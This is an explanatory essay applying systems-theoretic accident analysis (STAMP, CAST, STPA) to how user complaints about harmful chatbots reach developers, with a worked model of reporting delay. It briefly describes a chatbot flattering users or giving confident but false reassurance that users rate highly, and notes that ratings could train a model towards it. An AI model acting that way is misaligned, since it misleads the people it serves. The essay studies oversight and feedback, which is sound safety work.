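# How reports of harm from deployed language models reach their developers, and what happens when they do not

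## Feedback in systems-theoretic accident analysis

Companies keep changing their large language models after release. To improve a model, a company has to learn how it affects the people who use it. Engineers call such information "feedback", and systems-theoretic accident analysis, a branch of safety engineering, studies the accidents that happen when feedback is late or missing.

In 2006, Comair Flight 5191 crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, after its crew tried to take off from the wrong runway, which was too short for the aircraft. Construction had changed the airport's taxi route, and the airport had faxed the airline a notice for pilots. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, the airline's internal process left the notice out of the papers that went to the crew.

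When a chatbot or an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) causes harm, someone outside the team that built it may likewise have noticed the problem first. That person might be a user, a content reviewer, a researcher or a reporter. What happens to their warnings on the way to the people who can change the model or the product? And is late, filtered or missing feedback common enough to count as a recurring cause of such incidents?

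### Control loops and process models

Much of the vocabulary for these questions comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) set out an accident model named STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). STAMP treats safety as a problem of control, whereas traditional safety engineers look for the part that broke. In STAMP, a system is safe while its controls keep its behaviour within certain limits, called "safety constraints", and an accident means that the controls failed to keep it there.

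A thermostat illustrates the elements of a control loop. The thermostat is the controller, the heated room is the controlled process, turning the heating on or off is a control action, and the temperature sensor's readings are the feedback. The thermostat also needs what Leveson calls a process model, which is some representation of the room's current temperature, the target temperature, and a rule or two about how heating moves the room towards that target. If somebody mounts the sensor beside a draughty window, the readings stay low, the heating stays on and the room overheats, even though the heater, sensor and thermostat all work as designed.

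Real losses have followed the same pattern. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines at the moment of landing. Sensors on the legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals but left them out of the software requirements, and the software cut the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up. Leveson and Thomas ask which component failed, and there is no good answer.

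Human controllers also have process models, usually called mental models. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, explains that these can be wrong from the start, for instance because of poor training, or become wrong later, when feedback is incorrect, missing or delayed. Leveson and Thomas relay a case from a flight simulator at the University of Graz, where the rudder pedals kept breaking although the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly when it stops. The simulator did not reproduce the dip, so pilots kept braking, longer and harder than they needed to. Giving the pilots the missing feedback was a better remedy than blaming them or buying stronger pedals.

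With a chatbot, the controlled process is the product in conversation with its users. The controllers are the people who can alter the product, and their control actions include retraining the model, rewriting the instructions it receives before each conversation, adding a filter and withdrawing a feature. Feedback reaches them as complaints, ratings, flagged conversations and usage figures. Their process model is what they believe about how the product behaves with real users, not the language model itself. If they wrongly believe that the product handles medical questions well, they will leave it alone. In STAMP, this would be an unsafe control action, because they took a necessary action too late or not at all.

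Users differ from a thermostat's temperature sensor, which sends a reading whether or not anything is wrong. A user has to notice the harm, find somewhere to report it and think the report worth the trouble.

### The five parts of a CAST analysis

CAST, or Causal Analysis based on System Theory, is the method for applying STAMP to an accident that has already happened. The 2019 review *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* lists it as one of four widely used systems methods, alongside AcciMap, HFACS and FRAM. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) divides a CAST analysis into five parts: assembling basic information, modelling the control structure, analysing each component's role in the loss, identifying flaws in the structure as a whole, and creating an improvement programme. Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot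 and human factors expert, applied CAST to the Lexington crash, and his analysis gives an idea of what these parts involve.

The basic information is the loss, the hazard that led to it, the constraint that should have prevented the hazard, and the events in order. At Lexington the hazard was an aircraft operating on the wrong runway. No part of the aircraft had failed. The analyst then draws the control structure, a map of who controls what, with control actions going down and feedback coming up. Nelson's map runs from the flight crew through the airline and the control tower to the Federal Aviation Administration, and includes the airport authority and Jeppesen, the company that made the charts.

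For each component, the analyst asks what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that made sense to the people involved. The crew believed they were on runway 22 when they were on runway 26, and their airport chart did not match the taxi route in front of them. The airline had left the local notice out of the flight papers because it trusted the airport's recorded information broadcast to pass on such notices, but the tower had not put all of them in the broadcast. Each omission looks minor by itself, and only the analyst's map of the components shows that together they kept the notice from the crew.

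The analyst then examines the structure as a whole. Nelson's diagram marks some feedback lines as missing. The airport authority had not set up a way to hear about safety from the people who used the airport, and it believed that they would speak up if they were confused. Jeppesen's channels for customers to report chart errors were inadequate. Finally, the analyst proposes changes. Walsh and Schulker, who analysed an algorithm that allocated places in a health-care programme, recommended among other things that its operators collect and publish de-identified results, so that doctors, administrators and patients could see how it treated different groups.

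A chain-of-events account of the Lexington accident would be much shorter. The crew turned onto the wrong runway, did not compare the runway heading with the compass, and took off. In such an account, each event directly produces the next, and safety means preventing one of the events or putting a barrier between two of them. Retraining pilots would be an obvious remedy. Leveson and Thomas list the conditions under which breaking a system into separate components and events gives reliable results, and one is that these are not subject to feedback loops. An analyst who uses this method assumes there are no such loops, and so will have difficulty finding that one was missing.

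A weakness of CAST is that an analyst with enough imagination could probably find missing feedback in any accident, because the analyst draws the lines that should have existed as well as those that did. A finding that feedback was missing is therefore of little use on its own. It is more useful when the analyst can name the message, the person who should have received it, and what that person could have done in time.

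System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies the same model before anything has gone wrong. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* distinguishes it from CAST, which looks for the inadequate control that caused an accident, whereas STPA looks for inadequate control in a design. Analysts using STPA define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and work out scenarios in which these would occur. The standard list of causes to consider includes missing and delayed feedback. An STPA can therefore establish that a reporting channel might fail, but establishing that it did fail requires a CAST analysis or at least a decent record of events.

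### The control structure of a language-model product

A chatbot's developer trains or changes the model, and its deployer offers the model to users in a product. These may be separate companies, but one company often does both. The structure below is an illustration based on Leveson's general diagram, and real companies will divide the work differently.

Users, who talk to the product, are at the bottom of the hierarchy. The deployer's support staff answer their complaints. Trust-and-safety reviewers read conversations that users or automatic filters have flagged and decide whether somebody has broken the rules or is in danger. The product team decides on features, age limits, filters and the model's standing instructions. The model-training team can change the model itself. Executives, above them all, control launches, staffing and withdrawals. Outside the company, researchers test the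 product and the press writes about it, while regulators and courts act on the company from above through rules and penalties.

Leveson splits her diagram into two halves, system development and system operation, and says there will be interactions between them, "or at least should be". Support staff and reviewers work in operation, where the reports arrive, and the training team works in development, so a report about the model has to cross from one half to the other. Where the developer and the deployer are separate companies, it also has to cross a company boundary, which adds at least one hand-off. The deployer can rewrite its own instructions and filters in the meantime, but it usually can't retrain the model.

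A warning can take four routes through this structure. In the table, a hand-off means that one person or team passes the warning to another inside the company, which is assumed to be both developer and deployer.

| Route | Who receives the signal first | Path from there | Hand-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User report | A support agent | Trust-and-safety reviewer, product team, training team | Two to the product team, three to the training team |
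| Trust-and-safety escalation | A reviewer | Senior reviewer, product team, training team | Two to the product team, three to the training team |
| Researcher disclosure | Staff who handle outside reports | Safety or security team, then the product or training team | Two |
| Press coverage | The communications office | Executives, then the product or training team | Two |

These counts come from the illustration, and nobody has measured them. They also differ less than one might expect, and the people who handle a report probably matter more than the number of steps. A support agent's job is to settle one customer's problem, and a polite reply is enough to do that. Escalation, which means passing a flagged conversation or report to people with more authority, depends on a reviewer judging the case serious enough. A researcher who submits a flaw report (an outside notice that a model or product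 behaves in an unsafe or undesired way) has at least described the behaviour for somebody who might fix it, and one with a friend on the training team can skip the queue. A newspaper story reaches executives quickly, but it often appears only after somebody has been harmed. A click on a thumbs-down button can go straight into a database that the product team reads, but it doesn't explain what was wrong.

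A company can act on a warning in three ways. It can act on one account, for instance by suspending it, alert outsiders such as the police or a relative, or change the model or the product. Suspending an account may be the right response to a user who is planning violence, but if the chatbot had been helping with the plan, it will go on helping the next user in the same way. Suspension closes the feedback loop around the account but not the one around the product, and an alert to the police has the same limit. A record of swift action on a flagged conversation therefore does not by itself show that the feedback reached anyone who could change the product.

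### Five ways for feedback to fail

Suppose that a chatbot tells a user to take twice the safe dose of a medicine. Feedback about this can fail in five ways.

- Missing feedback: nobody produces or sends a signal. The user trusts the answer and so has nothing to report.
- Delayed feedback: the signal arrives after the time when acting on it would have prevented harm. The user complains the same evening, and support opens the message three weeks later, when other people have already followed the same advice.
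- Filtered feedback: somebody or something drops, narrows or weakens the signal on its way. The support agent files the complaint under "inaccurate answer", and the product team sees only a monthly total for that category.
- Misread feedback: the signal arrives, but the recipient takes it to mean something else, or a misleading signal outweighs it. The product team reads the complaint beside high satisfaction scores for medical answers and decides that the user must have misunderstood.
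- Unanswered feedback: the signal arrives and the recipient understands it, but no adequate action follows. The team agrees that the answer was dangerous and ships the next version without a fix.

By these definitions the notice at Lexington was filtered, since the airline received it but dropped it before it reached the crew. The Mars Polar Lander is closer to misread feedback, because a signal did arrive and the software treated it as a landing. The categories can blur, as when a delayed complaint sits in a queue until everyone has forgotten it and is, for practical purposes, missing. The distinctions still matter because the remedies differ. A better reporting form won't help a company that already understands the problem and has not acted.

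### Inadequate feedback as a systemic cause

Leveson's 2026 paper lists inadequate feedback among the systemic causes of accidents. It separates causes into three levels. The lowest is the "what", the events that directly produce the loss, such as an explosion. Above it is the "who" and "how", the conditions behind those events, such as a badly designed valve or an operator who did not notice something. The highest is the "why", the systemic factors that let these conditions arise. Leveson's examples include complacency, production pressure, poor management of change, and inadequate feedback, reporting and learning from operations and incidents. The events are usually specific to one accident, while a systemic factor can contribute to many different losses in a company or an industry, and Leveson expects the largest gains in safety from addressing systemic factors.

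One of the paper's cases is the explosion at the Texas City oil refinery. Audits there had identified serious risks but led to no intervention, and the refinery discouraged staff from reporting safety problems upward. Some feedback therefore went unanswered, and very likely some was never given. Cases like this show that the factor is real and can do great damage. They do not show how common it is, because Leveson gives a list with examples but no frequencies, and the examples come mostly from chemical plants and other heavy industry. Whether the pattern also holds for language models has to be tested. If it does, it should appear in incidents that otherwise have little in common.

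Another case in the paper shows how hard this can be to establish. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands, during a restart after maintenance. Operators had warmed the reactor with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had tested it again. Similar incidents had already happened at other Shell installations, where special conditions prevented an explosion.

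So a warning existed inside the company, and Leveson asks what became of it. Perhaps it never entered Shell's safety information system. It may have been there without the designers at Moerdijk checking, or they may have known of it but misread it as not applying to their plant. Leveson leaves these questions open, noting that some of the reasons for the management failures at Moerdijk can only be guessed at from the accident report. Investigators working from a control view, she adds, could have asked the people concerned why they decided as they did. Leveson nonetheless praises the official investigation of this major explosion for going well beyond a list of failures. A lawsuit or a news story about a chatbot will seldom contain as much information, and may well prove that a warning existed without showing where it stopped.

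## What theory says delay and filtering do

It is possible to work out how losing a warning affects the people who needed it, even when nobody can find where the warning stopped. STAMP takes its control loops from systems and control theory, where engineers have long studied controllers that receive information late, damaged or not at all.

### Conditions for control

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson gives four conditions for controlling a process. The controller must have a goal, be able to change the state of the process, have a model of the process, and be able to find out what state the process is in. Engineers call the last of these the observability condition. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* credits the list to a 1956 book by W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, and the claim that every controller needs a model to a 1970 paper by Roger Conant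 and Ashby.

A company with a chatbot generally meets the first two conditions, since it wants the product not to hurt people and can retrain the model or withdraw it. The model condition, which requires an up-to-date understanding of how the product behaves, is harder to meet because it depends on the fourth condition, feedback. A company that stops receiving feedback can still act, but on outdated information. Leveson cites a basic principle of systems theory, that no control system performs better than its measuring channel. Even an excellent training team, if it relies on user complaints, is limited by how well the complaints process works.

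A controller with a wrong model of the system it controls can take a harmful action, omit a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. For example, a product team might remove a safeguard because complaints have fallen, when users have only given up complaining.

People running a system have trouble noticing when their information about it is wrong or missing. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, an indicator in the control room showed whether a valve had power, not whether it had moved. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft whose wheels lock while it is still moving, so that the sensors correctly report a wheel speed of zero. They also warn that a controller may assume a default value when no feedback arrives. In a company, the default is probably that all is well, so a week without complaints about a model's medical answers looks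 like evidence that the answers were good.

### Time lags

Information that does arrive may come too late. Leveson describes three lags in a control loop. Dead time is the delay before the equipment responds to a command. A time constant is the delay before the process responds. Feedback delay arises because sensors take readings only at intervals. For a chatbot, dead time might be the days a team needs to approve and release a change, the time constant might be the weeks before users drop habits they formed with the old version, and feedback delay might be the month between two summaries of complaints. Together, these lags limit how quickly and how far a controller can reduce the effects of a disturbance.

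Different kinds of delay call for different responses. With dead time or a slow process, the controller has to predict the need for action before it arises, whereas with feedback delay it has to predict when its last action will have taken effect. A team that tightens a filter on Monday and reads last week's complaints on Tuesday could easily conclude that the filter does not work. Some delays cannot be observed directly, so the controller has to infer them. For example, a complaint is dated when the user wrote it, not when the product began giving bad advice.

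Faster feedback is often less accurate. In a public water supply, measuring the chlorine left in the water gives a quick hint of contamination, while laboratory samples give a more accurate answer later. Leveson thinks both are useful. A count of thumbs-down clicks and a careful review of conversations may complement each other in the same way.

One common way to cope with lags is to delegate decisions to people lower down, who get the information sooner. A chatbot company could let its reviewers switch off a feature without waiting for executives. Another way is feedforward control, which means acting on a prediction before any feedback arrives. In 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighter pilots were using newer radios that could not reach the helicopters' older ones. An order to use the older type of radio, which the pilots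 also had, would have made contact possible. But someone would have had to foresee the problem to give that order, because no signal from the helicopters could have revealed it in time.

### Feedback channels in an operating organisation

Leveson sorts the feedback that organisations commonly use into three types: audits and performance assessments, investigations of anomalies, incidents and accidents, and reporting systems.

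Auditors don't have to wait for a complaint to check whether the safety constraints hold and whether the designers' assumptions are still true. But outside auditors may go easy on a client they want to keep, and staff may behave well only until the auditors leave. An audit also achieves nothing if nobody acts on it, as happened at Texas City. In 1982, two years before the gas disaster at the Bhopal chemical plant in India, auditors there found leaking valves, bad pressure gauges and a broken alarm. The plant's manager claimed that all the improvements had been made. Leveson says that either this was untrue or the fixes didn't work.

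When something goes wrong, investigators often settle on a single "root cause", usually a physical part or a junior operator, because this lets the organisation make a cheap change without implicating its managers. Leveson wants investigators to be independent of those managers and somebody to check afterwards that the changes worked.

Reporting systems are the nearest equivalent to a chatbot's complaints process. Accident reports very often record that someone noticed an anomaly beforehand but did not officially report it. The usual recommendation is more training, but Leveson prefers to ask why people avoid the system. The form may be slow and awkward, earlier reports may have gone unanswered, or people may fear that what they write will be used against them. One large air traffic control project made reporting easier by letting staff copy an extra address into the email they would have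 sent about a fault anyway. Leveson and Thomas add that people rarely report a flaw they have come to see as normal, or one they caught before it felt dangerous.

Most of these examples concern employees, whom a company can train and instruct. Chatbot users have no duty to the company, so awkward forms and a lack of replies probably deter them more. They have less reason to fear discipline, though some will not want a stranger to read the conversation.

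Collecting many reports does not guarantee that anyone learns from them. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 began when a relief valve stuck open. Leveson notes that eleven such valves had stuck open at other plants in the previous nine years, and that a similar sequence of events had occurred at one of those plants only a year earlier. Plant operators had to report irregular events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which collected the reports but did not analyse them consistently. Babcock and Wilcox, the plant's engineering firm, had no formal procedure for reviewing them.

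Incentives can also distort what people report. In California's construction industry, a scheme rewarded workers with the fewest reported incidents, which gave workers a reason to hide small accidents. Managers thought that sites were becoming safer. The American Aviation Safety Reporting System instead encourages reporting by giving people who file reports some protection against punishment. It has led to quick corrections of unsafe airport conditions. But when NASA researchers studied nine years of its helicopter reports, breaches of federal regulations were by far the largest category, possibly because those are the events for which people want protection. Airlines avoid part of this problem by also collecting flight data automatically, which doesn't depend on anyone choosing to report. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), from a European association for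 safety and reliability, lists under-reporting, poor-quality reports and ineffective follow-up among the symptoms of a failure to learn.

### A simple model of reporting delay

A little arithmetic helps to show how delay and filtering differ. The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented, not measured.

Let U be the number of conversations a day and p the share that are harmful. Let r be the share of harmful conversations that users report, and q the share of those reports that survive every hand-off in usable form. Then:

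- harmful conversations a day = U × p
- usable reports a day = U × p × r × q
- expected wait for k usable reports = k ÷ (U × p × r × q)

Suppose a product has 1,000,000 conversations a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, or 100 a day. Users report 1% of the harmful conversations, or one a day. The support agent passes on half of the reports, the trust-and-safety reviewer passes on 40% of what arrives, and the product team passes on half of what it receives to the training team. The fraction of reports that reach the training team, q, is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the team receives an average of one usable report every 10 days. If it wants three before it acts, it waits 30 days on average. If deciding on a fix and releasing it takes another 5 days, about 3,500 harmful conversations take place before the release.

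| Change to the example | Average wait for three usable reports | Harmful conversations before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 3,500 |
| Double r or q | 15 days | 2,000 |
| Fix in 1 day instead of 5 | 30 days | 3,100 |
| Each of the three hand-offs takes 3 days | 39 days | 4,400 |
| A fourth hand-off that loses half the reports | 60 days | 6,500 |
| Users report nothing | No end | 100 more every day |

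If the fix takes D days, the total number of harmful conversations is k ÷ (r × q) + U × p × D. The first term is the harm that occurs while the team waits for evidence, and the second is the harm that occurs while it responds. A queue adds days to the response, whereas each filter lets through only a fraction of the evidence that reaches it, so the fractions multiply when there are several filters.

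The first term contains neither U nor p, so in the example 3,000 harmful conversations have to take place before three usable reports arrive, however many users there are and however rare the harm is. Those two factors affect only how long the reports take. If the harm affected 1 conversation in 1,000,000, the three reports would take over eight years, and the company would almost certainly have replaced the model by then.

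For a much larger product, the second term matters more. With 100 million conversations a day and the original rate of harm, three usable reports arrive in about seven hours, but 50,000 harmful conversations happen during the 5-day fix. A company in that position should work on responding faster first. In this model, feedback is more likely to be the bottleneck when the harm is rare, the product is small or users seldom report.

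The wait also varies by chance. If reports arrive independently and at random, the wait for three averages 30 days but will exceed 60 about 6% of the time. Chance makes it harder, too, for the team to tell whether its fix worked. Even if the fix did nothing, there would be a 5% chance of 30 days without a usable report and a higher chance of two weeks without one, so a two-week gap is weak evidence of success.

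### What the model leaves out

The training team receives its three reports mixed in with complaints about other problems. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the other conversations leads to such a complaint, and that these complaints survive the hand-offs at the same rate. About 3,000 of them would then reach the team in 30 days. Passing everything on would raise q, but the team would have to search through even more unrelated complaints to find the useful reports. People who monitor the side effects of drugs face a similar problem. They compare the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular effect with the share for other drugs. A high ratio can point to a side effect, but duplicate or biased reports can also produce one.

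Reports aren't independent of one another, either. Three complaints may come from one persistent user, or a forum post may prompt fifty in an afternoon. Whether one report gets through the filters can also be related to whether others do. If a company sorts complaints into ten categories of equal size, forwards everything in one and drops the other nine, its average pass rate is 10%, as in the example, but the training team will never hear about the harms in those nine categories. An average pass rate can therefore suggest that reports of every harm will get through eventually, when reports of most harms never will.

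The most serious omission is harm that users like. Somebody who enjoys flattery, or who receives confident but false reassurance about a symptom, has no reason to complain and may well rate the answer highly. Then r is zero and the wait never ends. It makes no difference how quickly a team could repair the model, because the team would never start. High ratings could even lead a company to train the model towards the behaviour.

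A company can look for harm itself instead of waiting for reports. If reviewers or an automatic checker read 10,000 random conversations a day, they would come across one harmful conversation a day on average, ten times the rate of usable reports in the example. They would still have to recognise the harm, which is difficult when the user seems happy, and somebody would have to pass on what they found.

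### Possible causes and common causes

In theory, if harm is occurring and the people who could stop it cannot observe it, they can correct it only by luck or foresight. A broken feedback loop allows harm but does not make it inevitable, because some safeguards need no feedback. Leveson describes a high-power outlet whose circuit runs through the door in front of it, so that opening the door cuts the power without any sensor. A chatbot company can similarly leave out a dangerous feature, or find a fault in testing before any user encounters it.

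Invented numbers cannot show how often broken loops cause harm, and Leveson and Thomas advise analysts not to make up likelihoods that nobody can know. For example, McDonnell Douglas estimated that an engine on its DC-10 airliner would lose power during take-off and damage the slats, movable surfaces on the front of the wing, less than once in a billion flights. According to Leveson, this happened four times in the first few years without causing alarm, and then led to an accident.

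Past disasters are also an unreliable guide to how often feedback fails. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) attributes many of them to organisations that ignored warning signs or failed to learn from earlier events. This is plausible, but disasters are the cases in which warnings did not work, and few people write about a complaint that led to a prompt repair. Hindsight also makes warnings seem clearer than they were, because a faint signal is hard to tell from noise until the outcome is known. A fair estimate would need a set of incidents chosen without knowing whether feedback failed in them, and a count of the warnings that prevented harm.

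## Published systems-theoretic analyses of AI incidents

One way to find out how often feedback fails would be to run a CAST analysis on each of a large set of AI incidents. Walsh and Schulker, data scientists at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, classified 100 incidents by the harm involved but analysed only one in full.

### One hundred incidents

The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which deployed AI systems caused harm or nearly did. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, had already labelled some of these cases by whether anyone had suffered or narrowly escaped tangible harm (injury, loss or damage), and whether AI had played a meaningful part. Walsh and Schulker concentrated on the cases that met both criteria.

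The incidents involved seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and property damage. These came mainly from AI systems that move around, though some came from medical decision-support software. A common hazard was failing to keep a minimum distance. People also lost freedom, income or benefits, mainly through systems used in social, judicial and workplace decisions, where the common hazards were imposing sanctions and withholding benefits.

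Walsh and Schulker conclude that these losses and hazards are not specific to AI, since a human driver can also get too close to a pedestrian and a human official can also withhold a benefit. But they think the unsafe control actions, and the scenarios in which those actions occur, may be specific to AI.

A CAST analysis covers feedback when the analyst examines those actions and scenarios, and their slides do this for only one incident. They wrote in the abstract for their September 2025 talk that they had applied CAST to nearly 100 incidents (MIT STAMP Workshop, *2025 STAMP Workshop Program / Schedule*, 2025). But identifying losses and hazards is only a piece of the first of CAST's five parts, so these incidents can't be used to estimate how often feedback failed. They would also be a doubtful guide to chatbots, since so many of the losses came from moving machines.

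Walsh and Schulker also say that certain unsafe control actions and scenarios recur across AI systems, and they suggest continuous monitoring as one solution. That may well be right, but they give no count of these actions or scenarios.

### The health-care risk score

The incident analysed in full is number 124 in the database. A health system ran a programme of extra care for patients with complex needs. Places were limited because the programme was expensive, so hospitals used a machine-learning model to give each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile got a place automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to a doctor for evaluation. A later analysis found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score. This suggested that other Black patients had missed out on care they needed.

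Walsh and Schulker identify the loss as death or injury, and the hazard as the system's failure to enrol high-risk patients. Their control structure has four controllers above the patients: the engineers who trained the model, the administrators who approved it, the model itself and the doctors.

The engineers were responsible for a model that would distribute medical resources effectively. They trained it on past insurance claims to predict patients' future costs, which they used as a stand-in for medical need. Some groups use essential medical services less than they need to, so their claims make them look healthier than they are. Walsh and Schulker say the engineers chose this measure because they knew little about the medical and social context, had no better measure of need, and received no feedback on how well the model worked in use. The lack of a better measure is a little hard to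 reconcile with one of the recommendations, which is to predict something like the number of active chronic conditions instead. Perhaps hospitals could have collected that number but had not given it to the engineers.

The administrators had to make sure resources went where they were needed, but they approved a model that predicted the wrong thing. They couldn't see how it worked, and they too lacked feedback on its effectiveness after deployment.

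The model appears in the analysis as a controller because it made decisions, including automatic enrolments. The engineers had in effect trained it to predict patients' future insurance claims, so it failed to assign some patients with complex needs to the programme.

The doctors might have corrected the model's mistakes, but they did not review the automatic enrolments. They trusted the model when evaluating other patients, and showed a similar bias themselves. This makes their review a poor safeguard and a poor source of feedback, because a doctor who shares the model's bias won't notice the mistakes it causes, and so won't report them.

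Looking at the structure as a whole, Walsh and Schulker note that the model had a great deal of authority. They consider giving doctors its score as advice or having it audit their decisions, but add that either change would work only if the doctors did not share its bias. Communication was also poor. Administrators and doctors did not know how the model assigned its scores, although they had knowledge that could have improved its design. Doctors, administrators and engineers all lacked feedback about the model's decisions and its performance in use.

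They suggest filling this gap by counting the active chronic conditions of enrolled patients. If Black patients with a certain score averaged five such conditions and white patients with the same score averaged three, the engineers would know that the score understated Black patients' needs, even without following the people the programme had turned away.

The missing feedback was therefore a specific message that should have reached people who could have trained the model to predict something else. The slides give no dates, so it is unclear how long the comparison had been possible before somebody made it, or how many patients an earlier comparison would have helped.

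A patient who missed out on a place would have struggled to tell that the score was unfair, because the unfairness was visible only across many patients. No patient's complaint was lost in this case, and a complaints form would have done little good. Somebody had to collect the data and compare the groups to find the unfairness.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as an example of poor risk perception. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) According to the paper, the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but failed to see that their choice of cost as a proxy hid it. This explanation fits the facts as well as missing feedback does. Poor risk perception explains why the engineers made the mistake, and missing feedback explains why nobody corrected it sooner.

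### The lack of a chatbot case

A full CAST analysis of harm from a chatbot or an AI agent is hard to find, and there may not be one in print. The September 2025 programme of the MIT STAMP Workshop, an annual meeting for people who use these methods, lists four CAST talks besides the one by Walsh and Schulker. They are about a Google Maps incident, an airline incident, the Sikorsky S-92A helicopter and radiation therapy. A thesis, a journal article or a company's internal report might still contain a chatbot case.

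The Google Maps talk comes closest, because it dealt with consumer software. Ruben Barroso, of Google, compared an ordinary root cause analysis of misnamed cities with a CAST analysis, and reported that CAST had led to more robust engineering solutions. His abstract suggests that technology companies can use CAST on their own products, but it does not mention feedback.

Published work from the March 2026 workshop also includes several applications of STPA. In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Negri (2026) proposed a safety supervisor for warehouse-type robots, arguing that traditional standards assume engineers have fully specified a machine's behaviour at design time. The Software Engineering Institute's *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI* (2026) is about a version of STPA for security.

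Outsiders would struggle to carry out a CAST analysis of a chatbot incident because they would have to find out why each decision made sense to the people who made it, and those people work for a company that may expect a lawsuit. According to Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, outsiders nearly always know what an AI system was for and can often find out which methods it used. They seldom know the exact cause of a failure, which experts have to infer. Aviation has long had mandatory incident reporting with analytical findings, but AI had no equivalent when Pittaras and McGregor wrote. If outsiders often can't establish the technical cause, they are even less likely to know who read a complaint and when.

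### STPA studies of AI

STPA studies at least show where analysts think feedback might fail. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied the method to three kinds of AI system: a linear regression model in the Netherlands designed to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning system in Canada for setting insulin doses, and text-to-image generators, which some artists use to make storyboards.

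The analysts chose systems whose developers they could work with closely. For the insulin system, the lead author met with two researchers monthly for eight months. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. Few people who study AI incidents from the outside get comparable access.

Rismani and colleagues keep STPA's usual search for missing feedback. They report that the method helped them trace a harm to the people who could reduce it, and supported continued monitoring for new hazards. Tracing a harm this way also identifies who needs to receive warnings about it.

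They also conclude that STPA needs adapting for AI. It developed around technologies such as aircraft and nuclear plants, where people broadly agree about what is unsafe, but they often disagree about whether an AI system has done harm at all. This disagreement affects feedback. If a user complains that an image generator produced a demeaning picture, one reviewer may treat it as a safety report, while another may filter it out as a matter of taste without breaking any rule.

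*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) presents prompts to help people responsible for AI systems see how they could lose control of those systems. The prompts go through a control loop part by part, from the controller's algorithm and process model to actuators, sensors and delays. The paper applies them to an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats, and includes scenarios in which the agency's sensors are at fault.

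In systems-theoretic analyses, an AI system can be the controller, the thing controlled, or both. A developer that retrains a chatbot is its controller and needs feedback about it, whereas an agent that watches other people's messages is a controller and needs feedback itself. A company could handle one kind of feedback well and the other badly.

Barrett and colleagues consider only a simple control loop during operation, leaving multi-agent systems and AI that modifies its own training for later work. A chatbot company with support staff, reviewers and product teams has many connected loops, so their prompts would have to be applied to one loop at a time. Neither they nor Rismani and colleagues set out to trace users' complaints to a training team.

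### Whether STAMP carries over to AI

Kroll and colleagues favour applying STAMP to AI but consider its usefulness there an open question. They see its record in other industries that combine people and technology as an advantage. They also think many people wrongly assume AI is too new for established ideas about safety to apply.

Kroll and colleagues first ask whether STAMP's tools need to change because developers specify AI systems differently from other software. An engineer who writes landing software decides what it should do in each situation. A language model learns from examples and ratings that its developers give it, so much of its behaviour was never written down. The change to STAMP might be modest, because it already treats feedback as essential. When nobody can predict how a product will behave, its developers have more reason to find out from its users.

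Kroll and colleagues also worry that putting social and ethical harms into the language of safety engineering may lose some of what activists and policymakers care about. They add that an analysis is valid only within the frame the analyst chooses, and that a more detailed frame can make people more likely to assume that a system is safe because it passed the analysis. For example, if an analyst maps every route by which users can complain about a chatbot but leaves out the people whom users defame with its help, the map won't show whether those people have a way to complain.

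They answer the claim that software is exceptional with the example of site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. These services rarely fail, though they are complex and change constantly. Reliability engineers collect information about risk and pass it to people who can act, and some companies agree in advance on thresholds that delay a launch if crossed. Technology companies can evidently run a good feedback loop when they decide the result matters.

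Outages are a fairly easy case, though. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, describe software incidents as slow responses, errors or a complete loss of service, all of which a computer can detect automatically. A chatbot may give dangerous advice promptly and without a software error. The example shows that companies can respond well to a clear signal, but not how they get one when the harm is in the content of a conversation.

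### From cases to a recurring cause

Even if somebody carried out 100 full CAST analyses of chatbot incidents and found inadequate feedback in 90 of them, there would be several reasons to hesitate before calling it a recurring cause.

CAST analysts can find missing feedback almost anywhere, even if each fault is uncommon. In a hypothetical example, a well-run company has 10 feedback channels, each with a 20% chance of looking inadequate to a careful analyst. If the chances are independent, the probability that the analyst finds at least one inadequate channel is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

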